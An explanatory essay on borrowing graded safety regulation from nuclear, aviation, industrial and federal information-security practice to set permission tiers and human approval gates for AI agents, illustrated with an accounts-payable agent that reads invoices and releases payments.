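# Setting AI Agent Autonomy by Consequence Class: What Graded Safety Regulation Offers

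## Graded regulation and AI agent permissions: the basic ideas

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out through other programs. An agent in a company's finance office might read a file, send an email or release a payment. Whoever deploys it must decide which of these actions it may take alone, which a person should review first, and which it may not take at all. The company loses most of the benefit of having the agent if a clerk has to confirm every action. But if nobody confirms anything, the agent can release a payment as freely as it reads a file, though a mistaken payment can cost far more.

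Safety regulators for reactors and aircraft cannot examine every pump as closely as the system that shuts a reactor down, so they sort systems by how much harm a failure could do and demand more proof of safety for those that could do more harm. Nuclear regulators call this the graded approach and have used it since the nuclear power industry began. Some designers of AI agents now do what looks like much the same thing, sorting an agent's actions into permission tiers. Each tier is a group of actions under one rule, such as free to run, needs review or forbidden. Whether agent designers can borrow the regulators' method depends a good deal on what each side is grading.

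An AI agent that works in accounts payable, the office that pays a company's bills, is a convenient test case. It reads invoices, edits supplier records (including bank details), sends emails and releases payments. A mistake in any of these routine actions could cost money, though some would cost more than others.

### Hazard, risk and rigor

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that hurts people or damages property or the environment. The current version is the Air Force's amended *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). For the payment agent, a wrong account number in a supplier's record is a hazard, and the mishap occurs when money goes to that account. The consequence is the resulting harm, which here is the lost money and perhaps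 a supplier who stops delivering. The Department of Defense counts monetary loss as a consequence alongside death and injury, so these terms also fit a finance office fairly well.

Likelihood is how probable the mishap is, and risk combines likelihood with consequence. "Combines" hides a choice, though. The IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes the international nuclear safety standards) gives two formal versions in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022). The fuller one keeps risk as a list of triplets: a scenario, its probability and a measure of its consequence. The shorter one collapses the list into a single expected value,

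$$R = \sum_i p_i C_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$ and $C_i$ its consequence. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100 filing error and a one-in-a-million chance of sending $1 million to a fraudster. Each contributes exactly $1 to the sum. A small company could absorb the filing error every week and might not survive the fraud. The IAEA itself calls it controversial to add up risks whose consequences differ so widely. A consequence class, which is a category that reflects how bad a failure could be, keeps the two cases apart.

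Another reason to rely on consequence is that the likelihood of deliberate attacks is hard to estimate. In safety work, engineers can often estimate probabilities from how frequently random failures occur. In security, the IAEA notes, likelihoods usually depend on human decisions, and analysts are very unlikely to be able to quantify them. The payment agent faces both kinds of risk. Some of its errors will be ordinary misreadings, which a company can count. Others will come from people who forge invoices to fool it, and the past rate of ordinary misreadings is a poor guide to what forgers will try.

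Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably. Nuclear operators collect the arguments and evidence for the safety of a facility or activity in a safety case. Rigor is how much assurance someone demands and how thorough and independent it must be. For software, the Department of Defense uses "level of rigor" to mean the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence that a safety function will perform as required. For the payment agent, low rigor might mean that a developer runs it on twenty old invoices and glances at the results, while high rigor might mean that the company hires an outside team to spend weeks trying to make it pay forged invoices.

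### What the graded approach asks for

The IAEA defines a graded approach for a system of control as a process or method that makes the stringency of controls "commensurate, to the extent practicable, with the likelihood and possible consequences" of a loss of control, and with the associated level of risk. Its separate definition for nuclear security makes protective measures proportionate to the potential consequences of a malicious act. That definition omits likelihood, presumably because nobody can estimate how often someone will attempt a theft. An AI agent that reads mail from strangers probably needs some controls based on each definition.

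Grading changes how an operator meets a requirement but does not waive it. The IAEA states in its 2023 safety guide on the graded approach for research reactors that all the safety requirements apply to every type of research reactor and "cannot be waived". The operator and regulator decide how much effort each requirement deserves and how to comply with it. The rigor of the analysis, the frequency of testing, the strictness of approvals and the degree of oversight can all vary.

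For example, every operator of a research reactor must write a safety analysis report, but how detailed it has to be depends on the hazard. The regulator must review the report before the project moves to its next stage. If the reactor is small enough that its radiation could not be a danger outside its own hall, a bounding analysis may be enough. This analysis assumes conditions worse than the reactor should ever produce and shows that the outcome is still acceptable, which works because the design leaves large safety margins. The operator of a high-power reactor usually has to discuss the design and the possible accidents in much more detail.

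The same logic would apply to a rule that someone must be able to reconstruct what the payment agent did. For reading an invoice, an automatic log entry might be enough. For a payment, the company might want a log that the agent cannot alter and an accountant who checks it every week. Keeping no record of "minor" actions is closer to what the IAEA calls exemption than to grading. Under exemption, a radiation source below a set level is free from some or all regulatory control. This is legitimate, but a low grade does not lead to it automatically, because regulators must decide on it explicitly, either by publishing a threshold or case by case.

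Grading can also make the rules stricter. Regulators from Canada, France, Russia and the United States examined this for small modular reactors, which are compact and often novel, in the SMR Regulators' Forum's *Report from Working Group on Graded Approach* (2018). Developers of these reactors tend to argue that a simpler plant with inherent safety features deserves lighter treatment. But such features have little operating experience behind them, so the uncertainties are large, and a claim of low risk based on thin evidence does not earn lighter treatment. In the past, regulators have responded by requiring wider safety margins or extra equipment in demonstration plants, or by restricting the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the plant may run.

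The SMR Regulators' Forum found many tools for grading but no consensus on how to apply them in specific cases. The IAEA wrote *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021) partly because most of its peer reviews of national regulators had ended in recommendations or suggestions about grading. Its method is to identify the decision, rank the factors that bear on it by their significance for safety, and then integrate them. The last step typically depends on professional judgement. Anyone who borrows this method for AI agents will be using one that experienced regulators still find hard to apply systematically.

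### Agents, permissions and the five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and that operates and takes actions in an environment. An agent acts through tools, which are software that lets it fetch information or change something, such as a mail program, a supplier database or a bank's payment interface. A tool call is a single request to run a tool with particular inputs, for example to pay $12,000 to a named supplier. A permission is a rule about whether a tool call may take effect, and a gate is the check that applies the rule. A person or a program can perform the check.

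An agent's permissions are what it is allowed to do, which can be more or less than it is capable of doing well. The payment agent might be able to pay a $50,000 invoice correctly and still have to wait for a clerk. It is more worrying when an agent is allowed to change supplier records without restriction but is bad at telling two similarly named firms apart.

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or confirming. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Eskins, Garcia and Rivera of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writing about reactor controls, instead treat capability as part of autonomy. They take autonomous control to imply the ability to decide and act independently under uncertainty for extended periods, while compensating for failures and learning from them. Treating autonomy as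 a design decision is more useful for setting permissions, since a company can keep the same model and tools and still choose how much supervision to add.

An agent's access to tools can be set separately from its autonomy. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can only call a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision, so it is highly autonomous but can do very little. Another agent may have many tools but stop to ask its user for feedback. A company worried about payments can therefore remove the payment tool, or keep it and require approval before the agent uses it.

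Feng and colleagues then sort autonomy into five levels, from lowest to highest, by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. They illustrate the levels with an agent that helps with a report on the economics of generative AI. The right-hand column below applies the roles to accounts payable.

| Role of the user | Who does what | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs. The agent helps on request, and any action it suggests waits for approval. | A clerk works through the invoices and asks the agent to pull out a total or draft an email. |
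| Collaborator | Both plan and both carry out tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time. | The clerk deals with disputed invoices while the agent matches the routine ones to orders. |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. | The agent plans the month's payments and asks the clerk which suppliers to put first. |
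| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a credential or reaches a consequential action. | The agent prepares the whole payment run and the clerk confirms it. |
| Observer | The user can read the activity logs and switch the agent off. | The agent pays the bills and the clerk can look at the record. |

These roles describe an agent's overall working relationship with its user, whereas permission tiers apply to single actions. The two can be used together. For example, a clerk could be an observer while the agent reads invoices and an approver when it is about to pay them.

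Most of the problems arise at the approver level. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users from rubber-stamping an agent's requests, and they point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. Consequence classes could address the second problem, because people can define them in advance instead of leaving the agent to judge in the moment, but they don't prevent rubber-stamping. Feng and colleagues also describe two agents, one that can earn revenue alone and one that fails unless a user gives a simple approval. A safety test that only checks whether an agent succeeds alone would rate them very differently, but their risks are similar in practice because the approval is so easy to give.

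### Grading evidence and grading authority

Both the evidence people demand before they trust a system and the authority they then give it can vary with consequence. The two are distinct but easy to confuse, because both produce a scale from harmless to dangerous.

Regulators mostly vary the amount of evidence they require according to risk. The IAEA applies grading to regulatory functions including writing rules, authorizing facilities, reviewing safety submissions, inspecting and enforcing. Many of its questions about these functions concern effort, such as whether the work put into a review or an inspection programme is in proportion to the risk. A more hazardous reactor needs a longer safety report and more inspections, but it can run if the evidence holds up.

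Agent permission schemes mostly grade what an agent may do on its own. A payment agent, for example, may read invoices freely but must wait for a clerk's approval before paying one. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to measure how often the agent would have paid the wrong supplier.

The two kinds of grading can lead to opposite decisions about autonomy. In a nuclear plant, some of the most consequential functions don't need a person to trigger them. The IAEA uses the term "grace period" for the time during which a safety function holds without any action by staff. Typical grace periods run from 20 minutes to 12 hours, and designers achieve them with automation, passive systems or the inherent properties of materials. High consequence in the plant is therefore a reason to demand strong proof and then let the machinery act alone, whereas in the finance office it is a reason to take the decision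 away from the machine.

Part of the explanation is surely that the proof is hard to get for AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which consultants wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the obstacles: developers generally do not specify the expected behaviour and the decision-making is opaque, so hazard analysis is very difficult, and testing has limits. If nobody can produce the evidence that would justify letting an agent pay bills alone, limiting what it may do is a sensible fallback.

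Nuclear regulation also includes some controls of this kind. A licence to operate a facility can require the licensee to get further approval before particular activities, which is very close to a gate on a single action. An unproven reactor has a restricted operating envelope, which limits the operator's authority directly because evidence is thin. The IAEA also recognizes registration, a lighter form of authorization than a licence, for low- or moderate-risk activities with simple procedures, a history of few safety problems and operations that do not vary significantly. A program that only extracts totals from invoices might meet that description. A general-purpose agent would probably not meet the last condition, because its work changes with every request.

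Feng and colleagues propose making an AI agent's authority depend on evidence through an autonomy certificate. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests, then certify the maximum level at which the agent may operate with one set of technical specifications in one environment. Adding a tool that could alter a database, for example, would require renewing the certificate. The evidence concerns how much the agent involves its user, so an agent could be certified even if it were poor at a task such as paying bills.

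Limiting an agent's authority shifts the need for evidence to the safeguard that enforces the limit. If a company relies on a clerk's confirmation to stop payment of forged invoices, the clerk has to notice a changed account number even late on a Friday, on the fortieth payment of the day. Whether the clerk will notice needs testing as much as any claim about the agent.

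## How regulators assign a consequence class

Before a company can match its checks on the payment agent to the possible harm, someone has to decide how bad each failure could be. Safety regulators have written procedures for deciding this. Nuclear contractors add up radioactive material, aircraft makers work through what happens when each function fails, and US government agencies rate their information. The procedures differ on whether to count existing safeguards and how to treat likelihood.

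### Adding up radioactive material

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and waste stores, and contractors run most of them. Its nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, requires the contractor to give each facility a hazard category, using the method in the department's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018). Category 1 means an accident could have significant consequences off the site. Category 2 means it could have significant consequences on the site but beyond the immediate area, and category 3 means only local ones. The rule does not require a safety basis, the documented analysis and controls that justify running a facility, for facilities that fall below category 3. The rule looks secure for now. The department's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a plan to put expiry dates on regulations, leaves it out because the federal scheme of financial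 protection for nuclear accidents depends on it.

The contractor starts with the largest amount of each radioactive isotope that the facility will hold, measured in curies, a unit of radioactivity. The standard lists a threshold quantity for each isotope. The category 3 threshold is the amount that, in a release, would give a dose of 10 rem to someone 30 metres away. The category 2 threshold corresponds to 1 rem at just under 300 metres. (A US radiation worker may receive 5 rem in a year.)

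Most facilities hold a mixture, so the contractor divides each amount $Q_i$ by its threshold $TQ_i$ and adds the results:

$$\text{sum of fractions} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i}{TQ_i}$$

A sum of 1 or more puts the facility in the category whose thresholds the contractor used. Suppose a waste store holds 40 curies of caesium-137 and 15 curies of strontium-90, two common products of nuclear fission. With the standard's thresholds, the sums are:

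| Isotope | Amount held (curies) | Category 3 threshold | Fraction | Category 2 threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 40 | 61.9 | 0.646 | 20,800 | 0.0019 |
| Strontium-90 | 15 | 26.5 | 0.566 | 50,700 | 0.0003 |
| Sum | | | 1.212 | | 0.0022 |

Neither isotope reaches its own category 3 threshold, but together they are enough to make the store a category 3 facility. The store would need about 450 times as much of the same mixture to reach category 2. If the contractor moved 6 curies of strontium elsewhere, the first sum would drop to 0.986 and the store would fall below category 3.

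A company grading its payment agent's actions might let it release any payment under $1,000 without review. That threshold limits the size of each payment, but the possible loss also depends on how many payments the agent can release before someone checks them.

In the table, strontium also has the lower threshold for category 3 but the higher one for category 2. The Department of Energy based the two sets of thresholds on different accident scenarios. Contaminated food, for example, counts toward category 3 but not category 2. The ranking of materials therefore depends partly on which accident the analysts assumed, even in a scheme this numerical.

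Contractors separately check the total mass of fissile material, such as plutonium-239, because enough of it in one place can start a chain reaction. Too much puts the facility in category 2 unless the contractor can rule out a chain reaction, and the higher-hazard result of the two checks applies. Category 1 has no thresholds. It covers reactors that are designed for 20 megawatts or more or have comparable hazards, and any other facility that a senior official puts there.

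### Why safeguards don't lower the category

The calculation leaves out sprinklers, filters, alarms and trained staff. This is partly for speed, because the initial category is a quick screen that requires no detailed computation. But when contractors do a proper hazard analysis for the final category, they must still work out the unmitigated consequence, the harm a failure would cause if no safeguard worked.

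The better reason is that the category determines how closely anyone examines the safeguards. If a filter could lower a facility's category, the facility would get a lighter examination because of a filter that nobody had yet examined properly. Similarly, having a clerk approve every payment is a poor reason to put payments in a low class, because the class should determine how carefully the company checks that the clerk does this well.

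The classification does take into account the material's physical form and some passive barriers. The threshold for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies because the table is based on a volatile or combustible form, half of which would escape in an accident. A contractor who holds it as a solid or in water may be able to justify a release of only 1 percent, which raises the threshold to about 600 curies, provided no other route of exposure then sets a lower limit. Contractors may also leave out material in sealed capsules that pass set tests for impact and temperature, but they have to keep records showing that each capsule still meets the test.

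Likelihood has almost no role in assigning the class. A contractor may drop an operational accident from the analysis if it is physically impossible, or if it would take many unlikely human errors that nobody would have a reason to make. An estimated frequency below one in a million per year is not enough to dismiss an accident. The reasons considered do not include an intent to cause harm, so the test leaves out sabotage. A company that copied this test for its payment agent would also leave out forged invoices.

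The thresholds are stated to three significant figures, but they can differ widely between versions of the method. Summers (2021), writing as acting chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, objected that contractors could choose among three versions. The category 2 threshold for plutonium-239 was 67.6 curies in one version and 162 in another, because they made different assumptions about how the lungs absorb the material. A facility whose contractor used the higher threshold could therefore hold more than twice as much plutonium and stay in category 3.

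The board's staff also found an error that had spread between versions. The 1992 thresholds reflected dose limits for single organs as well as for the whole body, but the text of the standard mentioned only the whole-body limit. The people who later recalculated the thresholds followed the text, which raised many of the category 3 thresholds. Summers also enclosed a complaint that when the quick screen puts a facility below category 3, the contractor does no final categorization, so nobody has to check whether an accident there could break open the sealed capsules that the screen left out.

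Exchange Monitor reported that the department removed the category definitions from the rule in 2020 over the board's objections, though contractors must still use the standard to assign a category.

### Research reactors: a rough category, then analysis

For research reactors, the IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements* first rates potential hazard as high, medium, or low, based on how far a radiological hazard could reach. The rating is high if the reactor could cause significant harm off the site, and medium if the hazard stops at the site boundary, as it typically would for a reactor of up to a few megawatts. It is low if no hazard could reach beyond the reactor hall and the attached experimental areas.

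Experts then adjust this first answer using eleven listed factors. Some describe the hazard, such as the reactor's power, the enrichment of its fuel and how close people live. Another is how easily staff can change the reactor's configuration, which matters because researchers often alter these reactors for new experiments. The list also includes the quality of the containment and any added safety features. The IAEA lets some safeguards influence the category, which the Department of Energy mostly refuses to do.

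In the second step, analysts take one safety requirement at a time and ask what would happen if the equipment or procedure it covers failed. They combine the answer with the reactor's overall category to decide how much effort to put into the requirement. A pump in a medium-hazard reactor may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Analysts use expert judgement throughout, and the operator has to document it and have it reviewed and approved.

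### Failure conditions in aircraft

Aircraft makers assign a class to each way a function can fail. They do this in a functional hazard assessment, which starts with a list of what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the ground. For each function, engineers consider total loss, partial loss and operation at the wrong time. They also ask whether the crew would know about the failure and which phase of flight the aircraft would be in. Then they describe the effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers, and choose a class.

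*ARP4761* (1996), a set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE, assigns the loss of all aircraft braking to four different classes, depending on whether the aircraft is landing or taxiing and whether the crew has warning. If the brakes fail on landing without warning, the aircraft overruns the runway at high speed, and the failure is catastrophic. With a warning, the crew can pick a more suitable airport and prepare the passengers, so the class drops to hazardous. During taxiing, an unannounced failure is major because the aircraft may roll into a vehicle or a building. An announced failure is classed as having no safety effect, since the crew can steer clear of obstacles and call for a tug.

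The European Union Aviation Safety Agency attaches a probability to each class in *AMC 25.1309*, its guidance for large aeroplanes. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses essentially the same scale.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety | No target |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
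| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from a short piece of arithmetic. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

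$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The European agency's guidance describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary. But the calculation makes the budget explicit and shows that the target for one failure depends on how many others there are.

An aircraft maker classifies a failure by its effect, regardless of its likelihood, and then has to show that the failure is rare enough for that class. The class also depends on what the crew can do. The warning about the brakes lowers the class because pilots who know about the problem can respond. A company might similarly argue for a lower class if its payment agent reports a changed bank account before paying. That argument would be weaker than the one for pilots, who are trained to handle such failures.

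### Government information systems

US federal agencies class their computer systems under two standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *FIPS 199* (2004) has agencies separately rate the potential effect of a type of information losing its confidentiality, its integrity (through improper alteration or destruction) or its availability. The rating is low for a limited adverse effect on the organization or on individuals, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one.

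NIST gives the example of a power plant whose control system holds sensor readings and routine administrative records. Disclosing the sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so the readings are rated high for integrity and availability. The administrative records are rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each property, the system takes the highest rating given to any information it holds. Managers then raise the system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate because a leak could reveal more about the system as a whole.

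Under *FIPS 200* (2006), the agency again takes the highest of the three ratings, this time as the rating for the whole system. A supplier database rated moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity (because a changed account number redirects money) and low for availability would count as high-impact.

The highest-rating rule is easy to apply and makes it hard to argue for a lower rating, but it doesn't add ratings together. A system with thirty types of moderate information is still rated moderate, whereas thirty amounts of radioactive material, each at half the threshold, would put a facility far above it. NIST's guide to applying the ratings asks agencies to consider whether a collection of information deserves a higher rating than its parts, but agencies have to judge this without a formula.

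### Who proposes the class and who checks it

| Scheme | Who proposes the class | Who reviews it | Does likelihood affect the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy facilities | The contractor | The department, which must approve any downgrade to below category 3 | Barely: contractors may drop only implausible accidents |
| Research reactors under the IAEA guide | The operator or regulator, with expert judgement | Reviewers in a formal management system | Not directly, though some safety features count |
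| Large aeroplanes | The manufacturer | The aviation authority | No, but the class sets a probability target |
| US federal information systems | The agency that owns the system | A senior official of the same agency | No, it enters in a later risk assessment |

The party that proposes the class usually also has to carry out the longer analyses and stricter controls that a high class requires, so it has a reason to propose a low one. Review keeps this conflict of interest tolerable. An aircraft maker has to persuade an outside authority, preferably before it has built a design around the class it would prefer. Federal agencies review their own classifications, and a company that classifies its own agent's actions is in much the same position. The Department of Energy falls between these cases, since it checks its contractors' classifications but also owns the facilities, and the safety board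 can only advise it.

### Should likelihood count?

The main argument for leaving likelihood out is that people are bad at estimating it for rare events. In his appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Everyone involved knew the consequence of losing a shuttle, so either group would have chosen the right class if it were based on consequence alone.

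Direct testing can't confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion flight hours either, because one aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Consequence is often easier to determine, because a contractor can measure how many curies of radioactive material a building holds.

A class based only on consequence over-controls remote events. A facility where only an extraordinary chain of accidents could release anything gets the same category as one where a small fire would cause a release. Reviewers have limited time, so reviewing the first facility leaves less time for the second. Classifying by consequence alone can also under-control frequent small harms. A $100 filing error stays in a low class even if the agent makes it a thousand times a day.

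The objection is stronger for an AI agent than for a nuclear store. The amount and form of the nuclear material limit how much harm a release can do. An email has no comparable limit, and it is possible to imagine a disaster that begins with almost any message. Without some test of plausibility, most of the agent's actions would end up in the top class, and the company would be back to confirming everything.

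The usual compromise is a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood rating with a severity rating to give a priority. The US military's system safety standard uses one. Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can give the smaller of two risks the higher priority. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and calls anything above 0.5 high. It rates a hazard medium if one score is high, and low if neither is. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets a medium rating, and its expected loss (likelihood times severity) is 0.09. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both gets a low rating, although its expected loss is about 0.14.

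Such reversals needn't be rare. Severe events are often less likely than mild ones, and Cox found that in such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a manager would do worse by following it than by choosing at random. He also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent.

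This doesn't justify classing by consequence alone, because a consequence class is in effect a matrix without the likelihood axis, so it groups together even more hazards of very different size. The aviation method seems the better answer to Cox, at least where someone can supply the evidence. Severity alone sets the class, and the maker has to demonstrate the likelihood separately, so a hopeful guess about it can't lower the class.

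Cox also objects that when the consequences of a hazard are uncertain, there is no objective way to put its severity in a single category. This objection applies to all of these schemes. A wrong payment might be a $200 overpayment that the supplier returns the next day, or a fraud that empties the account. Two careful accountants could agree on all the facts and still put "release a payment" in different classes, because one was thinking of the typical mistake and the other of the worst.

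## How the class sets the rigor of assurance

The class the two accountants choose for payments matters only if it changes what the company does. In nuclear organizations, a higher grade can mean more testing, fuller records, better-qualified staff and closer checks on suppliers, according to the IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System*. Three or four grades are usually enough. The schemes for aircraft software, industrial safety equipment and US nuclear plants put numbers on these differences, but the numbers measure quite different things.

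### Aircraft software

Developers of airborne software generally follow DO-178C (2011), a document from the US standards body RTCA. Software is assigned a level, from A down to E, based on the worst aircraft failure it could cause or contribute to. For each level, DO-178C lists objectives the developer must show it has met, such as having tests for the software's requirements. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the number of objectives at each level. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks the work can't be the person who did it.

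| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | As level B, and each condition can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | As level C, and every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
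| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Moving from level B to level A adds only two objectives, but the number that need an independent checker rises from 18 to 30. At the top of the scale, a higher class mostly means that a second person checks work the developer would have done anyway. The biggest difference in workload is between levels C and D. A level D developer tests mainly against the high-level requirements and doesn't have to review the source code. Level E has no objectives, but the developer still has to justify the claim that a failure would have no effect on safety.

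To illustrate the last column, suppose a program releases a payment if the invoice matches an order and the supplier's bank account is unchanged, or if a clerk has approved the payment. If the release is the only statement that depends on this decision, one test in which the program pays satisfies level C. Level B also requires a test in which the program refuses, perhaps because the invoice matches no order, the account is new and no clerk has approved the payment. Both tests would pass even if a bug made the program treat every account as unchanged.

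Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. With three conditions, this takes at least four tests. One must combine a matching invoice with a changed account and no approval, which is what a competent forger would send. The buggy program would pay that invoice during the test, so the developer would find the bug.

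A company could reasonably demand this of the ordinary program that decides which payments need approval, but the measure wouldn't be useful for the AI model inside the agent, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour as a list of conditions.

### Safety functions that must work on demand

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, grades the safeguard itself, such as the system that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function needed no more than about once a year, the level corresponds to a range of probabilities that it fails when needed. For functions used more often or continuously, the level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

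| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Engineers can find the level they need by dividing the accident frequency they could tolerate by the frequency they would expect without the safeguard:

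$$\text{highest acceptable probability of failure} = \frac{F_{\text{tolerable}}}{F_{\text{unprotected}}}$$

If the boiler would burst once in five years without the shutoff, and its owner could accept one burst in 10,000 years, the shutoff may fail on at most 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 of demands, or one in 2,000. This falls in the SIL 3 band. Likelihood therefore affects the level directly, unlike in aviation.

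The clerk who approves payments is a similar safeguard. If a forged invoice arrives about once a year and the company could accept paying one every 50 years, the clerk may miss at most one forgery in 50, which would be SIL 1. This target is modest, but the company would have to plant some forgeries to find out whether the clerk meets it.

These probabilities make most sense for hardware, which wears out and fails at random. Software fails because someone made a mistake in it, and it will fail again whenever the same inputs recur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore recommends development techniques for each level, and it recommends more of them, more strongly, at higher levels. It also requires the assessor to be more independent at higher levels, from at least an independent person for a SIL 1 function to an independent organization for SIL 4.

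Developers don't always need to build every part to the level required of the whole function. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how carmakers can meet their most demanding level, D, with two components that each meet only level B, provided the two are properly independent. A company might similarly use two less rigorous checks on each payment, but two copies of one AI model would be a poor choice because they would probably misread the same forged invoice in the same way.

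### Sorting equipment in a nuclear plant

US nuclear regulators originally specified a set of accidents that every plant must withstand, and they called the equipment needed to withstand them "safety-related". This equipment gets special treatment: quality assurance, testing and record-keeping beyond normal industrial practice. Operators later built probabilistic risk models, which estimate how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor's core. The models showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affected this risk and that some ordinary equipment affected it a great deal.

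The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 2004 with a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69. The current text, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* (eCFR), keeps the old division and adds a second to give four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-significant | RISC-1: keeps special treatment | RISC-2: the operator checks that its treatment supports the performance the risk analysis assumes |
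| Low significance | RISC-3: loses most special treatment | RISC-4: ordinary industrial practice |

The usual sorting method comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) relies on two measures of a component's importance. Let $R_0$ be the plant's current risk, for example the yearly frequency of core damage. Let $R_i^-$ be the risk if component $i$ never failed, and $R_i^+$ the risk if it had already failed. Then

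$$FV_i = \frac{R_0 - R_i^-}{R_0} \qquad\qquad RAW_i = \frac{R_i^+}{R_0}$$

The first measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of today's risk that involves the component failing. The second, risk achievement worth, is how many times higher the risk would be without the component. A component is a candidate for the significant class if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2.

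Suppose the model predicts core damage 10 times per million years. With a perfect backup pump the figure would be 9.99, and with no working backup pump it would be 50. The pump's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.01 / 10 = 0.001, well below the threshold, because the pump almost never fails. But its risk achievement worth is 50 / 10 = 5, so it counts as significant. A company that judged its safeguards only by past losses would overlook the importance of one that always works, which the second measure captures, because such a safeguard is involved in very few losses.

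NEI adds a third test for common-cause failures, with a threshold of 20. In its example, losing a motor-operated valve called A would multiply the plant's risk by only 1.7, below the threshold of 2. Losing valves A, B and C together would multiply it by 54, so all three are candidates for the significant class, though someone who looked at them one at a time might have thought each fairly unimportant. Valve A also qualifies because the Fussell-Vesely values for its failure modes add up to about 0.011.

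The operator runs these tests separately for internal faults, fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods, because a very cautious estimate for one could otherwise hide the results for the others. If the plant has no full risk model for fires or earthquakes, the operator uses a cruder screening method that puts more equipment in the significant class. Limited evidence therefore leads to stricter treatment, as the SMR regulators recommended for novel reactors.

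A panel of at least five experts then reviews the results. Together they must know the plant's operation, design and systems, as well as safety analysis and risk modelling. The panel can decide by simple majority. It can move any item up to the significant class, but it can't move an item down if the main risk model marked it significant or if the item is needed to keep several layers of protection in place. It has some discretion over items that only a secondary model flagged. The limit on downgrades is important because panel members typically work for the operator.

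For RISC-3 equipment, the operator no longer has to follow the NRC's quality assurance and event-reporting rules or many of its detailed testing requirements. The operator must still have "reasonable confidence" that the equipment would work in the accidents it was designed for, including earthquakes, so it must keep inspecting and testing the equipment and fix what is broken. It must also review the classification at least once every two refuelling outages.

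Treating one unimportant valve less strictly can't do much harm, but an operator may do the same for hundreds of items at once. Suppose 500 items each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.001. If one of them became three times as likely to fail, the plant's risk would rise by about 0.2 percent. If all 500 did, the risk would at least roughly double.

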